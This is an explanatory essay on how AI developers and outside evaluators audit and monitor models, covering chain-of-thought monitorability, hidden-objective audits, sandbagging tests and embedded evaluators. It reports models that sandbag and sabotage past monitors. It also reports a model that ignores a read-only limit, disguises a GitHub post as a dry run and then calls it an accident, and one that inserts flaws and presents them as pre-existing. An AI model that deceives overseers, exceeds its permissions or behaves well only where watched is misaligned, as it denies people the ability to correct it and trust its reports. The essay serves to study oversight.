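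Even written reasoning may not explain an action. OpenAI's researchers say they couldn't tell from o3's chain of thought why it took misaligned actions in some of their tests. During training, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" also increasingly referred to oversight outside the scenario, and people had to read many transcripts to notice.

Current evidence suggests that chains of thought are becoming less useful for catching misbehaviour. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

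When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. Because Astra was following instructions, these results show its ability to evade monitors, not its tendency to do so. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, so it thinks Astra may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

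OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor, Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often. But a model that is harder to monitor may be flagged less often because it behaves better, because monitors miss more of its misbehaviour, or both. If a monitor caught 90 per cent of one model's violations and 45 per cent of another's, it would flag the second half as often even if both behaved identically. Astra also did better in OpenAI's other alignment evaluations, so some of the improvement is probably real, but the flags alone don't show how much.

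The architecture of future models may make this harder. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's use of a looped Transformer in Astra alarmed safety experts. This design passes activations through the same layers more than once, so a model can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models do most of their reasoning without producing readable text. OpenAI says its own results show the need for auditing methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

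### Searching for a hidden objective

In an alignment audit, auditors go beyond a fixed set of tests, using whatever tools they have to try to work out what objective a model is pursuing. To measure whether this works, researchers need a model whose objective they know and the auditors don't.

Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained it on synthetic documents describing supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where it makes no sense. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents. Finally, they trained it not to reveal its objective when questioned.

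Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find it.

The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. One useful technique was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model had been trained to be secretive when responding as an assistant, and it could reveal more in another role. Anthropic included this kind of sampling in its assessment of Mythos Preview.

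This result is good evidence that access matters, but with only four teams, differences in skill or luck may also have affected the outcome. The audit was easier than a real one in some ways. The auditors knew there was something to find, and the training data contained documents describing the biases. Real training data is unlikely to include a description of, for example, the model's tendency to flatter people about their business plans.

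*AuditBench* (2026) is a broader test, with 56 models that have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as excessive deference to the user or opposition to AI regulation. The models don't reveal these behaviours when asked directly. The investigator is a language model with a choice of tools. Some tools that worked well alone gave the investigator little help, apparently because it didn't use them well or couldn't interpret their output. Models that had learned a behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to detect than models that had learned it from example conversations. This is another reason for caution about the earlier audit, whose model had learned partly from documents.

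When researchers plant a behaviour in a model to test an audit, they can check whether the auditors found it. Auditors who find nothing wrong with a commercial model can't check their result this way. Their only evidence for whether the model is harmless or has a well-hidden fault is how well the same methods found planted faults.

### Models that answer questions about models

In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) of Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, proposes training a model to do much of this investigation. This assistant would answer questions such as whether another model is reward hacking on a given task or treats users differently once it infers who they are.

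The central idea is to turn each question into a program that a person can run. To look for sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance, the program would do the following:

1. It has a language model write 20 tasks of some kind, such as moderately difficult coding problems.
2. It gives each task to the model under study twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without.
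3. It has another language model score the skill of each answer from 0 to 10.
4. It subtracts the average score with the label from the average without it, and reports whether the gap is more than 1.5.

If the answers average 7.9 without the label and 6.1 with it, the gap is 1.8 and the program reports sandbagging. Researchers would run a huge variety of such programs and train the oversight model to predict some of the outputs from the others. A person could then ask the oversight model which kinds of task produce a gap of more than 1.5, and check its answer by running the program on those tasks.

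This design is promising because she doesn't have to trust the oversight model's explanation. Steinhardt also points out that the training data can never be wrong, since each program's output is what happened when it ran. However, a program can produce accurate output and still be a poor test of the question. If a model recognised tests without the label, it might underperform both times, and the gap would be close to zero. The example also uses Qwen3-32B as the judge, which scored some of Olmo 3's answers in training, so any weakness in its judgment would carry over into the result.

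For the houseplant case, a program might take sound business plans, raise one cost above the price, move the two figures progressively further apart in the text, and count how often the model's reply mentions the loss. An oversight model could learn to predict how far apart the figures have to be before the model misses the loss. That would be more useful than a general accuracy score, though somebody would still have to think of asking about losses. This is still a research plan, which Steinhardt describes as a staged attempt to find out whether the approach works.

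### Watching the model at work

Monitoring after release has one advantage over testing because the situations are real. OpenAI applies automated misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools. This doesn't cover an ordinary chat in which a person pastes in a business plan and Astra replies without using tools. Even if it did, the monitor, like OpenAI's training monitor, probably wouldn't flag unearned praise for the plan.

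Anthropic ran a retrospective automated review of internal use of Mythos Preview. Attempts to get round restrictions appeared in less than 0.01 per cent of completions. Clearly dishonest behaviour appeared in less than 0.0002 per cent, or two in a million. For instance, when staff asked early versions to find security flaws in software, the model occasionally inserted flaws into its sandboxed copy and presented them as pre-existing. A person reading 1,000 random completions would have at most a 0.2 per cent chance of seeing a clearly dishonest one.

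People therefore mostly read what the monitor selects. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged metagaming, and reviewers confirmed it, in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal coding conversations and about 0.03 per cent of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The reviewers removed false alarms but couldn't add cases the monitor had missed, so the true rates may be higher.

Monitoring can also become less effective if models learn where it applies. OpenAI's researchers give the example of a model that works with sensitive data and reasons that nobody is likely to be logging its actions. They warn that developers may encourage this by accident when they turn failures found by monitoring into tests and train later models until they pass. A model that behaves well wherever it expects a monitor would pass every test made this way.

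When a fault is discovered in use, the record often shows clearly what happened but very little about why. In one of Anthropic's examples, an early version of Mythos Preview was told to take only read-only actions but needed information that it could get only by posting a comment on the code-sharing site GitHub. It tried to post one with a command that would also print a message claiming this was a dry run. When the system blocked the command, the model said it had been an accident. The transcript doesn't show whether this behavior came from rewards for finishing tasks, from examples in fine-tuning or from the pretraining corpus.

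Investigators usually look for a cause by comparing many cases with and without the behaviour. OpenAI needed several months to find out why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, even with a word to search for and many examples. A behaviour that occurs twice in a million completions gives investigators far less to compare.

Developers can often limit the harm from a model's behaviour without finding its cause. Mythos Preview very occasionally put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open, apparently just to show it to colleagues. Anthropic responded with classifiers and network controls that block such transfers. These controls protect the information but leave the tendency in the weights, so it may reappear in a form that the classifiers don't recognise.

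### What outsiders can see

Most of the evidence about commercial models comes from the companies that make them. Outsiders can partly make up for this if they can see the training data, the training process or how the company uses the model internally.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main datasets and kinds of source, including synthetic data, and the most heavily scraped web domains. Large developers must list the top 10 per cent of domains by volume of content.

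Such a summary of the training data might list a forum for entrepreneurs as a major source, but it wouldn't show which of the forum's threads survived the filters, what the raters preferred or how the reward model scored a frank answer. The summary was designed mainly to help copyright holders and others with a legal interest in the data, so it is unfair to expect it to explain a model's behaviour.

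The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose, not for how safe their models are. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when scores ranged from 14 to 95. The researchers changed some of the questions between editions, so the fall may partly reflect a harder test. Companies disclosed especially little about their training data and about how people use the models after release.

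Outside experts can assess a developer's claims better when they see unpublished material. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report on the automation of AI research and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a survey of how people used the model, which METR criticised for its sample size, the wording of its questions and other problems. Anthropic's conclusion could still have been right. Readers who hadn't seen the unpublished material would have had trouble criticising the support for it as confidently as METR did.

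In September 2026, Anthropic promised to go further by admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Anthropic's arrangement with METR came first. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published in October, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

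OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations followed in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, which includes model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. That covers much more of the production chain than a test of the finished model. Each agreement covers only part of it, however:

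| Evaluator and company | What it will examine | Some of the limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they can interview |
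| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics say OpenAI's terms fall well short of the pledge. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. She says conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask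 to speak to people not on the approved list. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

OpenAI's terms for what outside evaluators can publish have improved since the summer. When METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring, the company received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. According to Channel NewsAsia's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026), the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a newer arrangement, in which evaluators may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. They can't publish something they learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but they can report that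 OpenAI declined to confirm it.

None of these published terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. Evaluators can inform the people who can, and can embarrass a company that ignores them, which may often be enough. They also have limited time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' reports were often overconfident, wrong or missing important details. A team with fuller access would have even more to read and would probably have to delegate more of it.
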